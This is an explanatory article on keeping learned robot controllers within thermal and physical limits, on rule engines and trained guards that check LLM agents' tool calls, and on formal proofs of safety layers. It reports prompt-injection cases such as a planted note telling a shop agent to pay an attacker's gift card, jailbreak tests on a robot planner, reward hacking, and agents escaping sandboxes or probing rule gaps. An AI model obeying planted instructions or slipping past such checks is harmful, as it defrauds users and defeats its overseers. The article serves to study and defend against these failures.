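*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of reward to all twelve leg motors of a Unitree A1, with a limit of 60 °C. Its thermal model includes heat flowing between neighboring motors and from the onboard computer.

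Episodes lasted 20 seconds, so a motor that started cold would never have come near the limit. Qian and colleagues therefore started each episode with the motors at random temperatures, from well below the limit to 10 degrees above it. They also added random loads and steady pushes, because an unloaded robot rarely overheats.

On the real robot, with a 3 kg load and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, a policy trained without the temperature reward stopped after about 7 minutes because a front knee overheated. The policy trained with the reward walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery was empty. In simulation, it held its body higher and took more frequent steps. Its legs supported the same weight with less torque, much as standing is less tiring than squatting.

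But the policy also walked this way when its motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. Ségas and colleagues criticize the reward because the rate of heating depends on the starting temperature as well as the gait. In the simplified model above, a gait that would eventually heat a motor to 90 °C warms it 4.3 °C per minute at 30 °C, but only 0.4 °C per minute at 85 °C. The reward therefore depends partly on whatever starting temperature the simulator set for the episode.

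### Correcting the gait only when motors are hot

*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the robot's agile gait when its motors are cool. The researchers first trained a policy to cross rough terrain without accounting for heat, then froze it. A second policy, called a residual policy, receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to the first policy's target angles.

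The second policy's reward penalizes heating, with a weight that rises steeply above about 50 °C. It also penalizes the size of the correction, just as an intervention penalty discourages a safety filter's corrections. The policy therefore does little while the motors are cool.

Wan and colleagues compared this with a single policy that they first trained to walk and then trained further with the heating penalty. When the further training was on rough terrain, the policy ended up standing still. Standing still heats the motors less than climbing stairs, so the penalty had apparently outweighed the reward for moving. They had to do the further training on nearly flat ground to get a policy that still walked.

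On a real A1 with a 3 kg load, they tested the policies on a 650 m outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs:

- The first policy alone overheated a knee motor after about 5 minutes, less than halfway round.
- The single policy with the heating penalty fell on the way down some stairs.
- The combined policy finished the route in about 13 minutes, with its hottest motor below 50 °C.

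The 13 minutes is the length of the route and not a limit on how long the robot could have walked.

Avoiding the limit can interfere with the task when the motors are already hot. In simulated trials that started at 58 °C, the robot overheated about 70% of the time with the first policy and less than 10% of the time with the combined policy. However, with the combined policy it turned off course in about 70% of the trials on stairs and 45% on slopes. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the residual policy, which allowed the robot to change direction when a motor was heating quickly.

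### Rewarding a lower final temperature

A motor takes many minutes to reach its final temperature, which is longer than a training episode lasts. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalized the final temperature that the current gait would produce, which a thermal model can predict from about a second of walking.

They built the model from two runs of a real Go2, each more than four hours long. It covers the twelve motors and the body, and predicted motor temperatures in 21 other runs with an average error below 1 °C. During training, the simulator computes the penalty at every step:

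1. Average each joint's squared torque and speed over about a second.
2. Solve A × T_final = b, a set of 13 linear equations. A mainly describes how heat leaves each part, and b describes the heat produced and the air temperature.
3. Rescale each motor's final temperature so that 40 °C or less becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1: T* = max(0, (T_final − 40)/40).
4. Combine the twelve values into one penalty: 0.2 × (average of T*²⁰)^(1/20).

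The power of 20 makes the combined value depend mostly on the hottest motor. If every motor is heading for 60 °C, the combined value before the factor of 0.2 is 0.50. If one of them is heading for 80 °C instead, it rises to 0.88, whereas a plain average would rise only to 0.54. Ségas and colleagues chose not to penalize temperature differences between the motors because a policy could reduce that penalty by heating the cool ones.

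They also guarded against reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Moving air cools the motors, so the thermal model multiplies each front-leg motor's cooling to the air by

1 + 0.5 × v^0.68

where v is the robot's speed in m/s. At 1 m/s this factor is 1.5, and at 2 m/s it is 1.8. If the penalty used the measured speed, a policy told to walk at 1 m/s could lower its predicted temperatures by going faster. The extra cooling would be real, but the robot would be disobeying its speed command. Ségas and colleagues therefore used the commanded speed, which the policy can't change.

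The policy never observes temperature, so it uses the cooler gait all the time. The penalty was introduced only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the policy could already cross the training terrain. This delay may have helped the policy avoid the standing-still problem that Wan and colleagues ran into.

The next table gives the predicted final temperature of the hottest motor in simulation, at 1 m/s with a 5 kg load and air at 30 °C.

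| Training | Hottest motor (°C) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 131 |
| Ordinary reward plus a squared-torque penalty | 80 |
| Final-temperature penalty, weight 0.2 | 72 |
| Final-temperature penalty, weight 0.3 | 67 |

A weight of 0.3 made the robot follow speed commands less accurately on several kinds of terrain, so the weight on the real Go2 was 0.2. Even that weight increased the speed error on stairs by 18% to 19%.

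With the 5 kg load on flat ground, the ordinary policy walked in a crouch and overheated after 19 minutes. The new policy walked upright for 174 minutes and covered 10 km before the battery ran out, with its hottest motor 14 degrees below the cutoff. It used 142 W, compared with 244 W for the ordinary policy. With no load, on a factory circuit with a steep staircase and a ramp, the ordinary policy overheated after 111 minutes and 25 laps. The new policy completed 47 laps in 193 minutes on one battery.

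These tests don't show how much of the improvement required a thermal model. In simulation, the much simpler squared-torque penalty removed most of the excess heat, but Ségas and colleagues didn't report testing that policy on the robot. With the load, the real robot's gait led to a final temperature 4.6 degrees higher than the simulation predicted. The same error would put the squared-torque policy at about 85 °C in a 30 °C room, just below the cutoff.

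### A cooler gait that uses more torque

The Go2-W is a Go2 with wheels in place of feet. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to get it to complete a 2.8 km course in Tsukuba, Japan. With the manufacturer's controller, it overheated after 36 minutes on one attempt and 26 on another.

The hips were the cause because their motors had to work harder to hold the legs, which gradually spread outwards as the robot rolled forward. The wheels can't steer, so they couldn't roll the legs back into place. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a policy that lifts each foot about twice a second, which lets the leg return to its normal position.

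They compared the two controllers on flat ground at 1 m/s, in air at about 28 °C. With the manufacturer's controller, the temperature reached 84 °C and the robot shut down after 34 minutes. With the new policy, the temperature leveled off at around 60 °C and the robot was still walking when the test ended after 51 minutes. The table shows the average squared torque per motor, in (N·m)², which is roughly proportional to the heat from the windings.

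| Joint | Manufacturer's controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| Thigh | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Knee | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 40.3 | 46.3 |

The learned policy's total squared torque was 15% higher than that of the manufacturer's gait, but its squared torque at the hip was 62% lower. A penalty on total squared torque would have favored the manufacturer's gait, even though that gait overheats. Designers therefore need to consider how heat is distributed as well as the total amount.

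Matsuzawa and colleagues found temperature too difficult to include in training, but their design choices still produced the cooler gait. They penalized uneven effort across the legs and abrupt changes in the commands. When they undid their changes to both penalties, all three policies they trained went back to rolling without lifting their feet. Another of their learned policies, for rough terrain, also rolled and concentrated heat in a few joints, so a learned policy isn't enough to prevent overheating.

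In December 2025, the robot completed the Tsukuba course in all six attempts without overheating, using the rough-terrain policy only on stairs. Its hottest motor peaked between 51 and 68 °C. Cooler weather helped, since it was 7 to 13 °C in December, compared with 25 to 27 °C during the earlier attempts with the manufacturer's controller.

### The G1's fall and its speed limiter

The racing G1 fell when its firmware stopped the motors after about 50 m, a hazard that safety standards for walking robots also have to address. Inami and colleagues responded with a torque penalty in training, metal plates to carry heat away from the motors, and a speed limiter that acts before the cutoff.

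The limiter monitors the hottest motor driver. Above 120 °C, it lowers the maximum speed to 2 m/s over four seconds. At 127 °C, about three degrees below the firmware's cutoff, it commands the robot to stop while the motors still have power to keep it balanced. The limiter is a fixed rule, so it can protect the robot even if the policy has learned nothing about heat.

Inami and colleagues also set a maximum speed for each race at the games in Beijing:

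| Race | Maximum speed (m/s) | Hottest driver (°C) | Limiter acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5.6 | 123 | Yes |
| 400 m, first round | 4.0, then 5.0 | 106 | No |
| 1500 m | 4.0 | 119 | No |

In the 100 m race, the hottest driver went from 52 to 120 °C in 22 seconds. That fits within the policy's 40-second training episodes, so the time mismatch was less of an obstacle here than the lack of a realistic thermal model. Discounting would still have been a problem. At the speed of that race, 50 m takes about 12 seconds, or 600 decisions. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Inami and colleagues used, a penalty that far ahead counts for only 0.2% of its value.

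Their simulator did include one effect of heat. As a joint worked harder, its motor gradually produced less torque for the same command, with an assumed time constant of 5 seconds. This was meant to prepare the policy for weaker motors. The simulated motors never cut out. In principle, the loss of torque could also favor a gait that heats the motors less, but they didn't test whether it did.

### Comparing the endurance results

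The endurance tests on real four-legged robots differ in too many ways to rank the methods.

| Robot and test | Overheated after | Cooler policy ran for | Why the longer run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 3 kg, flat ground | 7 min | 27 min | Battery empty |
| A1, 3 kg, mixed terrain | 5 min | 13 min | Route finished |
| Go2, 5 kg, flat ground | 19 min | 174 min | Battery empty |
| Go2, no load, factory circuit | 111 min | 193 min | Battery empty |
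| Go2-W, flat ground | 34 min | 51 min | Test ended |

Each row appears to compare one run of each policy. The controller that overheated was a learned policy in every row except the last, where it was the manufacturer's. None of the longer runs ended in overheating, so they show only a minimum for how long the motors could have lasted.

Temperatures also differed between the runs being compared. Qian and colleagues tested outdoors and couldn't start both runs with equally warm motors. Ségas and colleagues tested the ordinary policy in cooler rooms than the new one (22 °C versus 26 °C on flat ground, and 23 °C versus 25 °C on the circuit). That difference favored the ordinary policy, so it can't explain the new policy's advantage.

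### Has any robot learned from its cutoff?

No policy in these studies learned to avoid the cutoff by triggering it. The simulators had no cutoff, and the cooler gaits came from rewards that people designed to reduce heat or spread the load.

A learned policy can also keep motors cooler by accident. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a policy that gets a G1 off the ground while heating its arm motors much less than the manufacturer's controller does. The policy apparently relies more on the legs, whose motors have over three times the torque limit of the arm motors.

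Training on real hardware would expose a policy to a real thermal cutoff, but researchers have usually tried to keep the cutoff from triggering. In *Autotuning PID control using Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the software paused a robot arm's training whenever a motor overheated and waited for the motor to cool. If the learner doesn't record these pauses, training won't teach it to avoid them.

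In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained small four-legged robots to walk in 80-minute trials, without a simulator. A cheaper version of the robot repeatedly gave overheating warnings during early experiments. In a separate test with its joints stalled under a heavy load, one of its knee motors shut down at 72 °C after about 30 minutes. Lupu and colleagues dealt with the heat by giving the standard version stronger motors and heat sinks. The reward counted only progress in the right direction, and the policy's standard inputs didn't include motor temperature, although the robot can supply it.

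## What happens when software agents act through fixed rules?

A rule engine checks each of a software agent's actions before it happens, unlike a thermal cutoff. It can stop most forbidden actions, but only if its rules describe them, and it often blocks harmless work too.

A language model acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request such as "refund order 1182 to card A". Ordinary software then runs the tool and returns the result as text. The rule engine sits between the model and the tools, where it checks each proposed call against its rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives some typical rules: refuse transfers above a set amount, allow only the tools that the task needs, and ask the user before deleting anything.

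### One rule and one call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such rules. One of their rules stops an agent from pouring liquid on the wrong object:

- Trigger: the agent is about to pour something.
- Check: the target is not on a list of things that may get wet.
- Response: stop.

Suppose an agent controls a robot arm, and a user tells it to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The agent plans five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, and pour. The first four don't match the trigger, so the engine allows them. Before the fifth, the engine checks the list of permitted targets and ends the task because the laptop isn't on it. It would have let the arm water a houseplant, since houseplants are on the list.

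The list names what the agent may do, so if its author forgets the kitchen sink, the agent needlessly refuses to use it rather than putting a laptop in it. A rule can also trigger a question to the user, a fixed substitute action, or another attempt by the language model. In the last case, the model selects the next action, so the response isn't hardwired.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested their rules on household tasks in ten hazard categories. Without the rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But they had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a few examples, they caught only 71% of hazards.

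Asking a person to review programs also means interrupting them for some that are harmless. In a second test, the agent received risky programming instructions and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 for review, and the researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of those harmless and let them run.

### Rules that a model writes

Writing rules by hand is slow, so some systems use a language model to write them and a fixed program to enforce them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that such rules can be unusable. A model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get started.

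The system checks the rules for such errors before using them. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 13% of those for a shop's. After that, no model takes part in the decisions, and each one takes microseconds.

The test used τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. Without the rules, 66.3% of the airline agent's changes to records broke the parts of the policy that the test could check. With the rules, 2.6% did. For the retail agent, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made fewer changes with the rules, 116 instead of 353, but completed tasks more consistently.

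That improvement is plausible because a wrong change can make a task impossible to finish. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking a bad call kept the task recoverable. However, the gates tested in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had no significant effect.

### The cost to harmless work

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. In an example from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a customer wants to exchange an item, and a note planted in the shop's data tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The engine blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms the correct version, and the engine allows that version.

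A language model drafted the 45 rules for LeanGuard's customer-service tests, and people corrected them. A machine-checked proof covers the engine that applies the rules. In tests with five language models, agents without the engine carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it carried out none. Task success was 72.7% without the engine and 68.9% when it blocked calls without explanation. When the engine also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the difference between this and the 72.7% without the engine could be due to chance.

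The downside was much greater in tests with planted or malicious instructions. The next table also includes Progent, which Yu and colleagues ran for comparison with NOMOS. In the version they ran, a model writes new rules for each task and a fixed program enforces them.

| System and test | Successful attacks: without → with | Harmless tasks completed: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, seven kinds of application | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
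| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |

LeanGuard's agents were allowed to read records but not change them, so any task that required a change failed. In the telecom tests, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate for those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The banking tests included only 16 harmless tasks, too few to establish whether NOMOS reduces task completion less than Progent does.

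Formal monitors that work well against attacks can still raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks but fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, combined a learned part with a fixed one. Their system, RoboGuard, checks the plans that a language model makes for a wheeled robot. It works in two stages:

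1. A second language model reads general safety rules, such as not harming anyone, along with a map of what the robot has detected. It turns them into formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One formula might say that the robot must never enter region 2.
2. A fixed program checks the plan against the formulas, step by step. If the plan satisfies them, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the program substitutes behavior that does.

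The second model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't address it directly. The fixed program provably enforces the formulas it receives, whatever the planner proposes, but it can't check whether those formulas are the right ones. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the learned stage, which in some tests had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon.

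The simulated tests of RoboGuard covered 70 harmful requests in three kinds of environment. With prompts designed to get past the planner's own safety training, the robot accepted unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. With RoboGuard, the rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal state. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all the unsafe plans from 35 harmful requests. The robot also completed every safe task, but there were only ten.

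The results depend heavily on the learned stage. In one set of tests, removing its step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the fixed program was the same. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. When a user asked the robot to hit a person it hadn't yet detected, RoboGuard let the robot explore and didn't block its approach until the person appeared on the map.

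### A guard that is itself a model

Some guards use a trained model to judge every call. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B to read a written policy and a proposed call, then decide whether to block the call. Fixed checks helped them select and balance the training examples, but the guard does not use those checks to make its decisions.

In a small pilot, the guard judged 180 calls, half of which broke a policy. Another model simulated the tools' responses. The table compares the guard before and after ten rounds of training on other environments.

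| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violations allowed (attack success) | 20.00% (18 of 90) | 2.22% (2 of 90) |
| Harmless calls blocked (over-blocking) | 34.44% (31 of 90) | 47.78% (43 of 90) |

Training prevented 16 more violations but also blocked 12 more harmless calls. A guard that blocks nearly half of permitted actions would be hard to use, and the pilot didn't measure whether agents could still finish their tasks.

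In the main test, which used environments more like those in training, the guard let violations through in about 8% of the episodes designed to cause them and blocked something in 6% to 7% of harmless episodes. A fixed checker could label every call in that test, so complete fixed rules might have done better, but Shang and colleagues didn't compare the two. Their guard is meant for policies that nobody has turned into code.

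### How this differs from a torque limit

A torque limit only compares one number with another, and a walking policy has no description of it, whereas a language model can read a rule and reason about what it permits. In Shang and colleagues' main test, an agent that hadn't seen the written policy carried out violations in 98.5% of the episodes designed to cause them. With the policy in its instructions and no separate guard, the same agent did so in 14.8%.

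An agent can also respond to a rule during a task. A language model's network is usually frozen, like a walking policy's, but the engine's refusal becomes part of the text the model reads next. In LeanGuard's tests, agents that received no explanation made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions, so they often tried the same action again. With an explanation, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions, and the share of blocked actions that they later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

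The same ability could help an agent find a gap in the rules without thousands of training episodes. A rule about individual operations can also miss the purpose behind them. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec with three default rules, which covered destructive file deletion, sending data out and access to system files. These rules weren't designed to detect an agent that had changed its goal.

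Some attacks do harm through the agent's written answer rather than through a tool call. In LeanGuard's customer-service and travel tests, these attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without the engine and 30.2% of the time with it.

A software agent may also be able to access the program that enforces its rules. A walking policy ordinarily can't rewrite the motor driver's firmware, because it outputs only joint targets and torques. If an agent can run commands on the computer that hosts its rule engine, the separation between the two depends on the permissions people have set and on how often the agent tries to escape. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic says its Claude Mythos 5.2 model showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

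*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes putting the engine entirely outside the agent and assuming that the agent may attempt anything. The engine also needs facts that the agent can't invent. LeanGuard takes them from the company's database and its own log, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer agreed. But its guarantee holds only if every call that matters passes through the engine.

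### Stopping the whole agent

A rule engine blocks individual calls, while a halt system works like a robot's emergency stop. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system for its research jobs that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company trains its most advanced models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

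A 35-second halt is slow compared with a motor driver, which would recompute its output at least 500,000 times in those 35 seconds. An agent that makes one tool call a second could make 35 more before it stopped. A halt system can therefore limit how long an incident lasts, but it can't prevent the first harmful call. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for an earlier check that would require developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it.

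## How is the logic of a safety layer proved correct?

Engineers can prove a safety layer correct without analyzing the policy above it, because the proof covers every command the policy could send. For the wall robot, that means every acceleration from −2 to +2 m/s², whether it comes from a well-trained network or a random number generator. Proving the policy itself safe would require working out how the network responds to every combination of sensor readings.

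Krasowski and colleagues set out the general form of the proof. It needs a check that takes a state and an action and returns "verified safe" or "not verified". An action passes only if every state it could lead to obeys the rules and has at least one action that would pass. Suppose the machine starts in a state that has such an action, and the layer lets through only actions that pass. Then the next state obeys the rules and has a passing action too, and by induction so does every state after it.

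The check may reject a safe action, which reduces performance somewhat, but it must never accept an unsafe one, because that would invalidate the proof. The check can therefore use a model much simpler than the real machine, as long as the model includes everything the machine could do, even if it also includes things the machine could never do.

Designers sometimes also narrow the meaning of "safe". In proofs for self-driving cars, for example, a crash that another driver made unavoidable may not count as a violation.

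### Model checking for shields

In model checking, a program examines every state of a finite model. The backward search that builds a shield is an example. When the search stops, every unmarked state has an action that leads only to unmarked states, whatever the wind does. This is the induction step of the proof.

The rules can involve time, such as a rule that the delivery drone must arrive within 30 minutes. The program turns this rule into a small automaton that tracks the time used so far, then combines the automaton with the map. Each state is then a position plus a time, and the program marks late states as unsafe, as it does crashes. This makes the model larger, so designers leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the outside temperature as an example of something to leave out.

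Without a deadline, the same search can't guarantee that the drone will arrive. No finite flight breaks the rule that it must eventually arrive, since it might still do so later. A shield can forbid moves that make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery, but a policy could obey the shield and circle near the start until the battery ran low.

### Reachability for a robot arm

A robot arm working next to a person has infinitely many possible states, so they can't be checked one by one. Reachability analysis instead calculates regions that contain every place the arm and the person could occupy over the next fraction of a second. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), Thumm and Althoff used this method to build a shield for a six-jointed arm. Thumm and colleagues later extended it to other robots, using a toolbox called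 SaRA to check whether the regions overlap.

The policy picks a new target for the joints about 5 times a second, and the shield can run 250 times a second. As in the later version, each check tests whether the arm could take one more step and still stop in time. If not, the arm follows the last stopping path that passed the check, which is kept in storage.

To check a step, the shield encloses the movement of each part of the arm in a capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends. It also uses capsules to enclose everywhere the person could be, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 m/s. The step passes if no arm capsule touches a human capsule before the arm has stopped.

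Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. Including the 4-millisecond step, a hand could travel about 61 cm before the arm stops. The shield therefore acts as if the hand could be anywhere within that distance, plus the measurement error, of its measured position.

The induction starts with the arm at a standstill, which counts as safe. From then on, the arm is always either taking a step that passed the check or following a stopping path that passed it. Every stopping path ends at a standstill, so the arm never touches a person while it is moving. The policy affects only which steps the shield checks.

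A person can still walk into the stationary arm. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes a second mode of the shield that allows contact but first slows the arm to 5 millimeters per second.

### From equations to machine code

A proof about a layer's design doesn't rule out a bug in the program that runs on the robot. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to the program itself for a small wheeled robot. They proved that the robot's distance to the obstacle ahead never falls below zero.

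Their model has a top speed V and a longest time ε between two decisions. At each decision, the controller has two options:

- If d ≥ εV, it may choose any speed v from 0 to V.
- It may always stop.

Between decisions, d falls at the rate v. The words "any speed" are what make the proof independent of the policy.

They proved the property in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. This proof depends on an invariant, an inequality that stays true throughout:

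d ≥ v × (ε − t)

Here t is the time since the last decision, so the right-hand side is the distance the robot could still cover before the next one. When the robot decides to drive, t is 0 and d is at least εV, so the inequality holds. While it drives, both sides shrink at the rate v, so the inequality still holds. When it stops, v is 0 and d no longer changes. Since t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, so d is never negative either.

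ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, then turns the proved model into a monitor the robot can run, which checks each speed the untrusted controller requests. A request passes if d ≥ εV and the speed is between 0 and V, or if the speed is 0. If a request fails, the program stops the robot.

The monitor's formulas use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. VeriPhy replaces each one with a pair of 32-bit integers, one no larger than the true value and one no smaller. If this leaves a comparison undecided, the program treats the request as unsafe. Finally, CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code. Machine-checked proofs show that each of these steps preserves the property. The more recent *HELIX* (2026) covers verified compilation of control systems to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers use.

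On the real robot, the top speed was 25 cm/s and a control cycle took up to 0.22 seconds, so εV was 5.5 cm. Bohrer and colleagues gave the robot a faulty controller that jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The program overrode the controller about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

The proof still relied on unverified parts, including the solver that KeYmaera X uses for arithmetic and the software that reads the sensor and drives the motors. It also assumed that the untrusted controller couldn't overwrite the safety program's memory.

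### What the proofs assume

A proof about a model makes a real machine safer only if the model fits that machine. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with a proved model of a bouncing ball, which would not make any car safer if its file were renamed "car".

The table lists the main assumptions behind the two proofs above.

| Assumption about | Robot arm | Wheeled robot |
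|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The arm follows its planned path exactly | The robot changes speed instantly |
| Disturbances | No human joint moves faster than 2 m/s | The obstacle stays still |
| Sensors | Errors stay within a known bound | The distance reading is exact |
| Timing | The arm starts each stored stop on schedule | Decisions are at most ε apart |
| Actuators | The joints can brake as hard as planned | The motors obey a command to stop |

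Some of these assumptions are false for the real machines, so designers add margins to compensate. The wheeled robot actually needs about 2.5 cm to stop, so its software subtracts that from the measured distance. Its sensor can be off by 3 cm, so the software also keeps a safety margin of about that size. For the arm, Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method that allows for deviations from the planned path.

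Designers can also choose to prove a property that requires fewer assumptions. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) proves that a robot keeps to its waypoints, not that it avoids obstacles. The proof therefore needs no assumptions about how obstacles move, but whoever picks the waypoints must ensure they are safe.

### Monitoring the assumptions

ModelPlex produces a second monitor that checks whether the world behaves as the model predicts. After each cycle, this monitor tests whether the elapsed time is at most ε and whether the new distance still satisfies the invariant. An obstacle that approaches too quickly can violate the invariant.

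The two monitors lead to different responses. If the controller requests an unsafe speed, the robot can stop, which is provably safe. If the environment behaves in a way the model rules out, the program raises an alarm, and the robot can only make its best effort, such as braking. The safety guarantee no longer applies because it depended on the environment matching the model.

The alarm can also come too late. Suppose the wheeled robot is 6 cm from an obstacle, so the program lets it drive at 25 cm/s. Normally the next decision comes within 0.22 seconds, when at least 0.5 cm is left, and the robot stops. But if the sensor's software hangs for a second, the robot has time to travel 25 cm, so it hits the obstacle. The monitor detects the delay only when the sensor responds again, after the crash. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about timing was false. A separate timer that cut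 the motors when no new command arrived could have prevented this crash.

Monitors can also raise false alarms, because they compare the world with the model and not with the safety rule. Platzer's bouncing ball has to stay below the height it was dropped from. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses speed, which triggers the monitor even though the loss helps keep the ball below that height. The wheeled robot's monitor allows more deviation from the model because it tests only the inequality used in the proof, not the exact distance the model predicts.

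Perception errors are harder to detect than late readings. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes how small, deliberate changes to a neural network's input can cause a system to break its safety rules unless its filter allows for such errors.

After a monitor detects a problem, the machine still needs a safe fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) studied simulated aircraft whose perception could fail at any moment. In one task, a drone had to cross an area where it couldn't land safely, such as a busy road. A planner that adjusted the normal flight to keep a fallback available avoided the danger, while one that didn't had to crash-land in the unsafe area. The simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they tested the fallback but not the detection.

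### What a proof costs

Much of the work behind a verified layer can be reused. For VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues added about 7,000 lines of proof to an existing 15,000 to verify a program that checks KeYmaera X's proofs. That program isn't specific to the wheeled robot. They also used VeriPhy on a train controller and on a model in which the controller sets acceleration instead of speed.

Checking a safety proof can also take little computing time. The proofs for these programs have around 200,000 steps. Bohrer and colleagues estimated that checking them inside a general-purpose theorem prover would take days, but their compiled checker took 6.5 seconds for the wheeled robot.

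The designer of a new layer still has to write the model and find the invariant. The rest of the proof is typically automatic for models of this size, but larger models can produce arithmetic that takes too long to solve. The wheeled robot's invariant was a single inequality. Finding an invariant for a humanoid with 29 joints is as hard as finding a safe set, so engineers often train a neural network to estimate the safe set instead.

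### Checking a learned filter

A learned filter brings back the original difficulty of verifying a network. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) proved that their filter keeps a machine safe if its network has learned exactly the right values. In practice the learned values aren't exact, so the guarantee doesn't hold. To compensate, they made the filter intervene earlier, by an amount they tuned through experiments.

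A computer can sometimes verify the network directly. Wang and colleagues describe one method that tests the network at many points and limits how fast its output can change between them. If the output is 0.1 at some point and can't change by more than 1 per meter, it stays positive for 10 cm in every direction. With enough points, these regions could overlap to cover the whole safe set, but the number needed grows very quickly with the number of variables.

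*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) alternates between training a network and trying to verify it, and lists four ways this can fail:

- The search keeps finding counterexamples that training can't remove.
- The search finds no counterexamples, but verification still fails.
- Verification takes too long.
- Corrections shrink the safe set until nothing is left.

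Statistical guarantees are easier to get. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats a learned safe set as a candidate and shrinks it until it passes a statistical test. The user might ask for 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the remaining set is unsafe. This bound applies to states drawn at random, so it doesn't cover a policy that has learned to exploit the unsafe states still in the set.

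### Searching for failures

When engineers cannot prove that a system is safe, they can search for failures. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) explains the standard method, called falsification. A program runs the system in simulation and scores how far it stayed from breaking a rule. The program then changes the inputs slightly and runs the simulation again, searching for lower scores.

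For the wall robot, the score could be the shortest distance to the wall during a run. One sequence of commands might bring the filtered robot within 40 cm of the wall, and a slightly changed sequence might bring it within 25 cm. The search would continue from there, and a negative score would mean a crash. The search doesn't require knowing how the controller works, but finding no crash in the time available doesn't prove that none exists.

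More recent methods look for whole regions where a filter fails. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) looks for two kinds of error in a learned safe set: states that already break a rule, and states that lead out of the set at the next step. An ensemble of decision trees divides the states into boxes and identifies those that probably contain errors. The method then draws counterexamples from these boxes to retrain the network.

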